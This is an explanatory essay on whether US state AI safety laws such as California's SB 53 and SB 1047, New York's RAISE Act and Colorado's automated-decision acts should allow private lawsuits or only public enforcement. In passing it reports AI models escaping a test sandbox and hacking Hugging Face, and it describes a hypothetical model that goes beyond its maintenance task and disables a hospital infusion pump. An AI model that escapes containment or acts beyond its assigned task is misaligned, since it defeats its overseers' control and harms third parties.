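# Private Lawsuits or Public Enforcement Only in AI Safety Laws

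## What an enforcement clause has to decide

A statute that sets duties for AI developers needs an enforcement clause, which specifies who may take a violator to court and what the court may order. Legislatures mostly choose between two models. Under public enforcement, only government officials can enforce the statute, usually a state attorney general or an agency. A private right of action lets private persons sue over violations of the statute.

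For their broadest AI laws, US states have so far preferred public enforcement. California's SB 53 covers developers of the most capable models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Only the attorney general can collect its penalties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also rules out private suits under the statute (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Colorado's law on automated decisions, which starts to bind companies on the same day, creates no new private right of action, according to its official summary (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). By contrast, California's SB 243, on companion chatbots, lets a person who suffers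 an injury from a violation sue the operator (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025).

A "no private right of action" clause bars only lawsuits based on the statute itself. People can still sue under tort law, the general law that requires those who wrongfully cause harm to compensate the people they harmed, unless the statute bars those suits too.

### One skipped test, with and without an injury

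Suppose Larch, a large AI company, publishes a safety framework, as California and New York require of developers its size. In the framework, Larch promises to test before every release whether the new model can break into hospital networks on its own. Larch then falls behind schedule and releases a model without running the test.

If nothing goes wrong, the attorney general can still sue. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, a copy from an archive of AI laws) and New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Senate Bill 8828*, 2026) both count a large developer's failure to follow its own framework as a violation that carries a civil penalty, which is money the violator pays to the state whether or not anyone was harmed. Such a suit is pre-harm enforcement, meaning legal action against a violation before it has injured anyone or damaged anything. Hospital patients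 might have good reason to want that test run, but they have no claim, because the statutes don't give them one and they have no loss for tort law to compensate.

Now suppose a customer has the model do routine network maintenance, the model strays into a hospital's systems and shuts down an infusion pump, and a patient suffers a lasting injury. The attorney general's case barely changes. The injury might increase the penalty, since both states tie the amount to the severity of the violation, but the patient gets none of the money.

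The patient has a tort claim, but a difficult one. *Liability for Accidents*, by the legal economist Steven Shavell (2008), describes negligence as the dominant rule, under which an injurer pays only if its care fell below the standard that courts set. Strict liability, under which an injurer pays however careful it was, applies mainly to especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives. The patient would therefore have to prove that a careful developer would have run the test. The patient would also have to prove causation, by showing that the test would have revealed the ability to break in and that Larch would have acted on the result. Larch's published promise is good evidence of carelessness, but it does little to prove causation.

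Under a private right of action like the one in SB 243, the patient would not have to argue about what a careful developer does, because the legislature has already settled the duty. The patient would still have to show that the injury resulted from the violation. A successful plaintiff under SB 243 recovers actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The $1,000 is statutory damages, a sum fixed by law that the plaintiff receives without proving the size of the loss. The court can also grant an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, which here might require Larch to run the test. Larch would also have to pay the patient's lawyer.

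| Basis of the suit | Test skipped, no harm | Test skipped, patient injured |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier statute with public enforcement | Attorney general, for a civil penalty | Attorney general, for a civil penalty |
| Statute that lets injured people sue | Nobody | The patient, for damages, an injunction and legal fees |
| Tort law | Nobody | The patient, for compensation, on proof of carelessness and causation |

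California adds one more possible plaintiff. If Larch fires a safety engineer for telling the attorney general about the skipped test, the engineer may be able to sue for retaliation. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes this as a private right of action for whistleblowers, including legal fees. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and it protects their jobs but doesn't let them enforce the safety framework.

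### Three kinds of law and their victims

How much a drafter gives up by leaving out private suits depends on whom a violation hurts, which varies widely among AI statutes.

A frontier-safety law governs developers of the most capable AI models and aims to prevent catastrophic harm. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define the risk in the same words: death of or serious injury to more than fifty people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades the control of its developer or user, or commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Violations are much smaller events, such as a company publishing no framework, misstating its risks, reporting an incident late or breaking its own protocol. There is usually no identifiable victim at the time, but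 there may be thousands if the feared accident follows months or years later.

An automated-decision law covers AI used in decisions about individuals. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), for example, applies to education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. Victims under such a law are identifiable and often have written notice. In Colorado, a company that uses a covered system to turn someone down must send that person, within thirty days, a plain-language account of the decision and the system's part in it. Some duties, however, protect no particular person. A software developer that gives its business customers poor documentation breaks the law even if nobody has applied yet. Discrimination is also hard to detect from one refusal, since a rejected applicant rarely knows how the system treated everyone else.

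Chatbot laws often aim to protect children or users at risk of suicide. SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol against content that encourages self-harm and, at least every three hours, to remind users they know are minors to take a break. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* lists age estimation and self-harm protocols among the requirements of the Chatbot Safety Act, which Colorado passed in 2026. When an operator neglects such duties and a user comes to harm, the victim is one person with a family and a record of the conversation. It is hard to say who has been injured if the operator only fails to file its annual report with California's Office of Suicide Prevention.

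Policy analysts often sort these laws differently. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a survey of 210 bills from 42 states, groups frontier models and chatbots as "technology-specific" and treats automated decisions as a matter of use. That grouping makes sense for a compliance department, but for enforcement it combines the two kinds of law that differ most. A breach of a chatbot law may harm someone the same day, while a breach of a frontier-safety law can go years without harming anyone.

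### The drafter's choices

The drafter has to decide who may sue. A statute can give that right only to the attorney general or to anyone the violation injures, and many statutes outside AI give it to both. The drafter can also choose differently for each duty. California, for example, lets only the attorney general enforce its safety framework requirements but lets employees sue over retaliation.

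A related choice is whether harm must have occurred before anyone can sue. SB 53 and the RAISE Act let the attorney general act on the violation itself. SB 243 requires "injury in fact", roughly an actual and concrete injury, and the chapter itself gives no public official an enforcement role. Under that statute alone, no one can sue an operator for lacking a self-harm protocol if no user has been injured.

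An enforcement clause also has to decide how much a violator owes. A civil penalty can be large regardless of anyone's loss (up to $1 million per violation under SB 53), while compensation depends on the loss and may be tiny. In an example from Shavell, precautions costing one hundredth of the harm would prevent it, but the harm is smaller than the cost of a lawsuit. No victim sues, so the company has no reason to take the precautions. Statutory damages and payment of the winner's legal fees both address this problem, but they also make suits attractive when the violation did little damage, which is why companies resist them.

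Last, the drafter must decide what happens to claims under other laws. Statutes usually preserve them with a savings clause, which says that the statute leaves rights and duties under other laws intact. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 243 each contain one, so Larch's injured patient keeps the tort claim. A legislature could instead make the statute the only remedy. If that statute also allowed only public enforcement, the patient would have no claim.

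### Shavell's four factors

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares private suits that make injurers pay after an accident with safety rules that a public authority sets beforehand. Which works better depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the full harm, whether the injurer may escape suit, and what each system costs to run.

The comparison does not exactly match the choice between private and public enforcement. A private right of action is a hybrid, in which the legislature writes the rule in advance and the injured person enforces it afterwards. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983) assumes that firms must meet the regulator's standard before they may operate, so the question of who enforces the standard does not arise. The factors are still useful because defendants who cannot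 pay or who escape suit weaken enforcement through any lawsuit that has to wait for harm, whether it is brought under tort law or a statute.

The first consideration is who knows more about the risk. A regulator who cannot see each firm's circumstances has to set one standard for all, which makes safer firms spend too much on care and lets more dangerous ones spend too little. Liability leaves the firm, which knows its own risks, to decide how much care to take. For a catastrophic AI accident, the developer probably knows its model better than officials do, though officials may know more about what a would-be weapon maker still lacks. SB 53 and the RAISE Act work around regulators' limited knowledge by requiring each developer to write its own framework and follow it. For a harmful chatbot conversation, private suits have the advantage because the operator knows its product and the user or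 the family usually learns of the harm before any official.

Limits on ability to pay weaken the case for relying on private lawsuits for the largest accidents. Lawyers call an injurer judgment-proof when its assets would not cover the harm. Such a firm has too little reason to be careful, because losses beyond its assets fall on someone else. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on frontier AI, cites strong evidence of this effect in environmental cases. Compulsory insurance can correct it, since premiums make the firm pay for the expected loss in advance. A catastrophic accident could easily exceed the worth of the company behind it, since the statutory definition starts at $1 billion in damage and a pandemic would cost vastly more. An established operator can pay for the harm from one chatbot conversation, but a small start-up might not be able to.

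An injurer may also escape suit altogether, because the harm is hard to trace or because it is spread thinly over many people. Shavell's model puts this together with ability to pay. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *h* the harm. Society wants the smallest total of *x* + *p(x)h*. A firm with assets *y*, facing a probability *q* that anyone sues, minimizes something else:

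*x* + *p(x)* · *q* · min(*h*, *y*)

A hypothetical developer worth $5 billion that could cause $20 billion of harm and has an even chance of escaping suit would take precautions as if the harm were $2.5 billion, an eighth of the true amount. Shavell's 2008 overview explains that courts could in principle correct for escape by multiplying damages by 1/*q*, where *q* is the chance that the developer is held liable, but a larger award doesn't help if the firm cannot pay the smaller one. Investigators would look hard for the cause of a catastrophe, but might still fail to prove that an attacker who had other tools could not have succeeded without a particular model. A chatbot transcript identifies the product, but some victims will never connect their harm to it, and others will lose too little to justify a lawsuit.

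The last factor is administrative cost. Lawsuits cost nothing until harm occurs, whereas a regulator has to be paid every year. But Shavell cites estimates that lawsuits cost a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Continuously supervising a few very large developers costs little compared with the possible loss from a catastrophic accident, and New York charges those developers for its new oversight office. Officials could not review millions of chatbot conversations, so relying on lawsuits over the harmful ones saves effort, provided that this does not also attract large numbers of trivial claims.

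In Shavell's model, using both liability and regulation is best over a wide middle range of cases. The regulatory standard can then be somewhat lower than regulation alone would need, because the threat of liability pushes the riskier firms to do more than the standard demands. That is a reason to include a savings clause in any statute with modest duties. But the result depends on firms being able to pay and victims probably suing. If either condition fails badly enough, liability adds nothing, and the regulator should set the standard as if tort law did not exist.

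## Giving the attorney general power to act: SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Much of the argument over when an attorney general may act against an AI developer goes back to SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, first proposed broad enforcement powers. He later accepted amendments that allowed the largest penalties only after a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat.

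### SB 1047 before and after its amendments

An early version of SB 1047 created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee developers. Before training a very large model, a developer had to work out whether it could rule out hazardous capabilities, such as making a biological weapon much easier to build. If it could, it had to certify this to the division under penalty of perjury. If it could not, it had to adopt safeguards that followed the division's guidance. The division would also advise the attorney general on possible violations.

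The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analyzes the bill's March 20, 2024 text, which let the attorney general sue on reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the act. A court could then issue an injunction, order the developer to delete the model, award damages to the people harmed or order a full shutdown. According to the analysis, "these remedies" required harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but it is unclear whether this condition applied to every injunction or only to some of the orders. The civil penalty, which appears separately and without that condition, could reach 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one. On that reading, a developer could have owed millions of dollars for a missing certification even if nobody was harmed.

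Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offered that summer to support the bill if the legislature changed it. It objected mainly to the division writing detailed guidance that the state would enforce before any harm occurred, which it considered too rigid for such a young technology. The amended bill came out of an Assembly committee in August. In a letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) placed it about halfway between the original and its own proposal. The amended bill eliminated the division but moved some of its powers to another state agency.

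Under section 22606 of the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer would owe the main penalties only if its violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or was itself "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The caps stayed at 10 and 30 percent, but were based on the market price of the computing power used to train the model. Some smaller penalties had no such harm condition. For example, a cloud provider that failed to check which customers were training very large models would owe up to $50,000 for a first violation.

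The attorney general could still ask for an injunction over any violation, even without harm or an imminent threat. A court could have ordered Larch, the hypothetical developer that skipped a promised test, to run the test before anyone was hurt. Larch would have owed no penalty until the model shut down the infusion pump, unless the court accepted that releasing an untested model was itself an imminent threat.

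### The dispute over acting before harm

In its letter, Anthropic still objected to the injunctions, calling them "a vector for overreach". It gave no example, but an attorney general who thought a company's tests were too weak could have asked a judge to block a release. SB 1047 prohibited releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of mass casualties or comparable harm, and it required developers to take "reasonable care" in testing. Anthropic argued that how to test for catastrophic risks was still a research problem and that companies were better placed than most to solve it. It preferred to let each company design its own safety protocol and have courts consider the protocol's quality if a catastrophe followed. Even so, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

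Supporters of earlier action worry more about what happens while the state waits. Nathan Calvin is general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 1047. He argued for earlier action again in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-source AI tools. OpenAI had been measuring the models' hacking skills with their safety filters switched off. In KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Calvin compares the company with a lettuce producer that withdrew its lettuce during a food-poisoning investigation, before anyone had confirmed it as the source. He says OpenAI could not explain how it would prevent a repeat. An injunction could require the company to fix its test environment before another incident, whereas a penalty imposed afterward would do little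 to prevent one.

Both sides have a point, but about different duties. Whether a company ran a test it had promised to run is a question of fact, and a judge can order the test without settling a scientific question. It is much harder to decide whether a model's risk is "unreasonable", and a wrong decision could keep a useful product off the market. SB 1047 allowed injunctions for both kinds of duty, but a narrower clause could have limited them to duties that a court can check easily.

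Newsom's stated reasons for the veto were mostly about which models the bill covered. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He did not cite enforcement as a reason. In the same message, he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he called for clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors. However, coverage cannot fully explain the veto. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also applies only to models trained with enormous amounts of computing power, and it differs from SB 1047 much more in its duties and penalties.

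### SB 53: smaller penalties, available sooner

SB 53 allows penalties even when no harm has occurred, but caps them at $1 million per violation. They apply only to large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, and only for failing to produce a required document, making a misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow their own framework. The penalty clause does not provide for injunctions, although the attorney general might still be able to seek one under California's general law on unfair business practices.

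SB 53 also dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. In a case over a skipped test, the attorney general would compare the company's conduct with its own document. This removes most of what Anthropic had feared from enforcement before any harm occurs, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

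The disadvantage is that a company can reduce its exposure by promising less, because an attorney general cannot enforce a promise the company has already withdrawn. According to KQED, a recent index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels.

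Outsiders can rarely tell that a company skipped a test, so enforcement also depends on employees who report it. SB 53 lets some of these employees sue if the company retaliates. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. The employee can also ask for a temporary injunction while the case continues.

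Few people qualify, however. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics had sought. An engineer from outside the safety team who noticed Larch's missing test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 1047 had also covered corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risk.

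### New York's RAISE Act, before and after

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with penalty caps ten times as high as the current ones. A summary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, gives the original caps as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Only the attorney general could sue under the bill.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum, in which she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, brought the act close to SB 53. Her complaint about vague duties does not by itself explain why the amendments also lowered the penalties,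 but the new cap for a first violation, $1 million, matches California's.

The amendments removed several duties along with the higher penalties. The original act prohibited a developer from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it separately required appropriate safeguards. DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that both "unreasonable" and "appropriate" would be hard to interpret. The amended text omits both duties and instead requires a large developer to write a framework and comply with it. It also omits the requirement for an annual independent audit.

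The attorney general also lost sources of information. Under the original act, developers had to give the attorney general their unredacted safety protocols, according to another summary on Mondaq, and report safety incidents directly. They now report incidents to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. That office only has to consider passing the reports on to the attorney general. Developers must keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, but the act doesn't specifically give the attorney general the right to see them.

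Law firms differ on who enforces the amended act. Davis Wright Tremaine says the Department of Financial Services has broad enforcement authority, while Davis Polk says the department and the attorney general divide the work. The text of S8828, the amending bill in the New York State Senate, supports Davis Polk's description. Under section 1427, the attorney general sues for the penalties of up to $1 million and $3 million, which cover the same four failures as in California.

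Section 1428 gives the department's new office a much smaller power. Large developers must register with the office, and after notice and a hearing it can charge them $1,000 a day for failing to register or for leaving false information uncorrected. A developer that stayed unregistered for a year would owe $365,000. The office can also collect unpaid contributions to its running costs, but it cannot penalize a developer for skipping a safety test.

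The office can still issue rules that add reporting and publication requirements, and the attorney general could probably sue a large developer that ignored them. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the office, which may review their reports but doesn't have to.

The amended RAISE Act has no injunction clause and no protection for whistleblowers. To get an injunction, the attorney general would have to use New York's general law against repeated illegal acts in business. An employee who suffered retaliation would need to rely on the state's general whistleblower statute.

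Illinois adopted a frontier-safety law, SB 315, in July 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think tank's comparison of the three states' laws, describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. But Illinois went further on audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that large developers there will need an independent audit every year from 2028. Audits help enforcement because they can reveal a skipped test without a whistleblower or an accident.

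### Penalties for a $200 million model

Suppose a large developer spends $200 million on the computing power to train a model and then violates the law. The table shows the most it could owe.

| Law | What must have happened | First violation | Later violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | A violation that caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety | $20 million | $60 million |
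| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | A violation, with or without harm | $10 million | $30 million |
| RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | A missing document, misleading statement, unreported incident or broken framework, with or without harm | $1 million | $3 million |
| SB 53 | The same four failures, with or without harm | $1 million | $1 million |

SB 1047's caps rose with the cost of training the model. For a $1 billion training run, they would have been $100 million and $300 million, while the other caps would have stayed the same. SB 1047 covered newly trained models only if they cost more than $100 million to train, and just above that threshold its caps were almost the same as those New York first adopted.

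A penalty deters a violation only if its expected cost, allowing for the chance of escaping it, is more than the company gains by breaking the rule. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that California and New York count as large, takes in about $1.4 million a day. If skipping a test brings a release forward by a week, a single $1 million penalty may well be worth paying. The total could rise if a court counts several violations, such as the skipped test and a published report saying the test took place. A company may also worry more about bad publicity and later lawsuits than about the penalty.

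For skipping the test, Larch would immediately face a small penalty under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sought an injunction immediately, but a large penalty only after an accident. Neither approach combines the power to stop a dangerous violation with a penalty large enough to deter it. The RAISE Act as passed came closer, because its $10 million penalty did not depend on harm.

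### Whether officials can use these powers

Because private parties cannot sue under the statute, a violation goes unpunished if the attorney general lacks the staff or evidence to pursue it. New York has started to prepare by creating the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET), which Attorney General Letitia James announced on November 17, 2026 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*). Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, leads the unit.

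ASSET will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and provide technical expertise for other investigations. It will also work on chatbot laws, digital scams, privacy and AI-generated intimate images. Those areas produce complaints from identifiable victims, so they may displace work on frontier safety. ASSET will depend on the Department of Financial Services, whose new office has opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

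California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in February 2026 that his office was expanding its expertise through an AI oversight program. Hu and Dastin (2026) reported in *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* that the legislature was considering a bill to require such a program.

The known record of enforcement under SB 53 is short. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against misbehavior by models with high cybersecurity risk, and the group said OpenAI had released the model without them (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The dispute shows a weakness in enforcing a company's own promises,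 since a company that writes an unclear promise can argue for the reading that suits it.

The Hugging Face hack tested a different part of SB 53, the requirement that developers report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The state said the hack fell below the threshold. According to KQED, the requirement covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. SB 1047 would probably have required a report to the attorney general within 72 hours, because its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener called SB 53 strong in July but by September was arguing that Newsom should have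 accepted the original bill.

Bonta opened a formal investigation of the hack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes an inquiry into incidents involving OpenAI and its models, alongside wider monitoring of the industry's compliance with California laws. That leaves open whether the case will involve SB 53. An attorney general can investigate an incident that the developer had no duty to report, but has to learn about it some other way. In this case, Hugging Face and OpenAI both disclosed the hack publicly.

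The largest group of state cases against an AI developer so far relies on general consumer law. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida did so in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases aided suicide or violence. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young users. The attorneys general could sue without a frontier-safety law, but they could point to users who had already been harmed, which they could not do in a case over a skipped safety test.

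## Deciding whether individuals may sue under the statute: Colorado and the arguments on each side

The attorneys general suing OpenAI rely on general consumer law, which private citizens in most states can also use. Colorado attached its law on automated decisions to its general consumer statute, so the legislature had to decide whether to allow private suits under that law. It excluded them in 2024 and again in 2026.

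### The private suits that Colorado excluded

The Colorado Consumer Protection Act prohibits many unfair and deceptive trade practices. The attorney general and district attorneys can enforce it, and the Colorado Judicial Branch notes that the legislature also gave consumers a right to sue for damages. Under the terms reproduced in Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 6-1-113*, a customer injured by a deceptive practice can recover the actual loss or $500, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The customer can recover three times the loss if there is strong proof of bad faith. A class action, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of many people, can recover only actual losses, legal fees and an injunction. Anyone who sues frivolously or to harass must pay the defendant's legal fees.

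The 2024 act, SB 24-205, required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions such as lending and hiring. It made any violation an unfair trade practice under Colorado's consumer protection law. If the act had stopped there, a tenant or borrower harmed by a violation could probably have sued. A job applicant might have had a harder time, because the consumer protection law mainly protects customers.

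Colorado's act, as published by FindLaw, gave the attorney general "exclusive authority" to enforce it and expressly provided no basis for private suits. The bill as introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *SB24-205* (2024), had also given district attorneys a role in enforcement.

Some businesses still expected lawsuits. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that many feared that plaintiffs would exploit ambiguities in the act. They had some reason to worry because the act preserved claims under other laws, so a rejected tenant suing over housing discrimination might have cited a violation of the AI act as evidence.

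### The 2025 dispute over liability

Both 2025 attempts to rewrite the act failed. At a committee hearing in May, the Colorado Technology Association opposed the first bill, SB 25-318, while the state AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions, stayed neutral. The committee then voted 5–2 to drop the bill on a motion from the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025).

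In August, Rodriguez tried again with SB 25B-004. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-004* (2025) lists the AFL-CIO, the ACLU of Colorado and Consumer Reports as testifying in support. The industry groups TechNet and CCIA and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce asked for amendments. The committee's version, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025), ruled out a private right of action even though the advocates favored the bill.

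The dispute was over lawsuits under existing laws. SB 25B-004 would have made an AI developer and the company using its system jointly and severally liable when the system helped to break any law, so a victim could have collected the full damages from either. For example, a tenant who had suffered discrimination could have collected from the software developer if the landlord couldn't pay. The bill originally protected developers whose customers had misused a system. Simon (2025) recounts in *Colorado's AI Act* that a tentative deal collapsed after Rodriguez removed those protections. He then withdrew the liability provision, but too late to save the deal, and the legislature only delayed the 2024 act until June 30, 2026. Representative Brianna Titone, the bill's House sponsor, told The Colorado Sun (2025) that big technology companies "do not want any liability".

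Other legislators wanted to restrict lawsuits further. Jacobin's *Colorado May Bar Consumers From Suing AI Businesses* (2025) reported that a bipartisan group was proposing to stop consumers from suing businesses whose AI broke consumer protection laws. The ACLU of Colorado's *Coloradans Announce AI Sunshine Act to Protect Communities from Tech Discrimination* attacked a rival proposal as the "Big Tech Immunity Act". Such proposals threatened existing rights, so advocates had reason to defend those before asking for new ones.

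Nationally, some advocates have gone further. The Online Civil Rights Act, a model bill that the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law published in 2023, would let individuals sue over discriminatory algorithms. In Colorado, stricter liability under existing laws was enough to defeat a compromise, so a new right to sue would probably have met at least as much resistance.

### The 2026 act and its one enforcer

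Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189 on May 14, 2026. It repeals the duty to prevent discrimination and instead requires companies to give notices, correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a person review an adverse decision. The new law again excludes private suits under it and overrides any part of the consumer law that conflicts with the attorney general's exclusive power to enforce it.

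Penalties under the consumer law can reach $20,000 per violation, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. Each consumer or transaction counts as a separate violation, so failing to notify 1,000 rejected applicants could in theory cost $20 million.

Before suing, however, the attorney general must notify the company and give it sixty days to fix the violation, if a fix seems possible. The attorney general can skip this cure period for knowing or repeated violations, and the requirement expires in 2030. Suppose a landlord's software rejects an applicant because of a wrong eviction record, and the landlord never sends the required explanation. If the landlord sends it within sixty days of the attorney general's notice, the landlord may owe no penalty, even if someone else has rented the apartment by then.

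*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, objects that people cannot hold companies accountable in court for violating their rights. They depend instead on public enforcement, which has a very small budget. For the first year, the act gives the state's Department of Law $46,190 and assumes it will need 0.4 of a full-time employee, or about two days' work a week. The department may have other staff to draw on, but it also has to write detailed rules by January 1. From 2028, the attorney general must report to the legislature each year on the number of lawsuits filed and cure periods offered, which will at least show whether the act is being enforced.

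Relying on one official to enforce the law carries another risk, which appeared when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the 2024 act in federal court as unconstitutional in April 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the company and the attorney general jointly asked for a pause. The court ordered the attorney general not to investigate or sue over any violation occurring up to fourteen days after its ruling on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The order also covered any replacement that the legislature passed that session. Because only the attorney general could enforce the act, xAI's lawsuit paused enforcement against every company. The order would not have bound private plaintiffs, though the companies they sued could have raised the same constitutional arguments.

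### Industry's objections and the advocates' replies

*Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, written by Philip Goldberg and Josh Hansen for the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, argues against private enforcement. Both work at Shook Hardy & Bacon, a law firm known for defending companies. Goldberg is the managing partner of its Washington office and a senior fellow at the institute, and Hansen is an associate in the firm's privacy and AI group in Denver. They accept that people injured by AI should be able to seek compensation under existing laws, but they oppose letting private lawyers enforce new AI regulations.

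Goldberg and Hansen's main objection is that such suits often involve no injury. They describe a woman who filed more than 600 disability-access lawsuits over hotel websites in five years, although she didn't intend to stay at the hotels. California once had similar problems, with lawyers suing car dealers for writing "APR" instead of "annual percentage rate". In 2004, California voters restricted consumer suits to people who had lost money or property. Goldberg and Hansen list a lawsuit over Subway sandwiches that were half an inch short among those that led to the vote, but that example doesn't fit, because the article they cite about it dates from 2013.

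The objection is weaker against the suits Colorado excluded, because the state's consumer law already requires an injury. Advocates can also reply that without a notice, people may not know they were injured. If the landlord never explains its decision, the rejected applicant may not learn that the eviction record was wrong, let alone prove that the error led to the rejection.

Companies also complain of pressure to settle. A trial and appeals can take years and cost millions of dollars, so a company may settle even if it expects to win. The pressure is greatest when the law sets a fixed sum for each violation and a class action multiplies that sum by thousands of people. Colorado's consumer law avoids this by limiting class actions to actual losses.

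Advocates see compensating victims as part of the purpose of private lawsuits, because civil penalties do not go to the victim. Colorado courts can order compensation when the attorney general sues under the consumer law, but a victim cannot force the attorney general to sue.

Another complaint about private lawsuits is that courts rule inconsistently. Goldberg and Hansen point out that federal courts have disagreed about how much injury a plaintiff needs, and some have accepted a single unwanted text message. Colorado's attorney general, by contrast, can write one set of rules on what a notice must contain. But courts will have to interpret those rules no matter who sues, and a legislature can prevent some of the disagreement by defining the required injury itself.

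The argument from prosecutors' discretion is stronger. Goldberg and Hansen say it can be hard to tell whether an error came from the developer, the company using the system or the user. A public prosecutor can investigate first and ask for a correction instead of a penalty. Goldberg and Hansen cite California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who said in 2021 that 75 percent of companies complied with the state's privacy law after receiving a notice to fix a violation. A private lawyer who is paid only for winning or settling has less reason to accept a correction.

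Discretion also allows an official to do nothing, whether for lack of money or for political reasons. In May 2025, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, asked the legislature to delay the 2024 act by a year. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, Weiser (2025) warned that even if the bill amended the act as proposed, the duties on companies using AI would create "a massive enforcement challenge" for his department. His main concern was that the act was badly designed, and he may have been right. But a person harmed by a violation would have had no other enforcer. A better-funded office, such as New York's new ASSET unit, is less likely to lack money, but enforcement still depends on one official's priorities.

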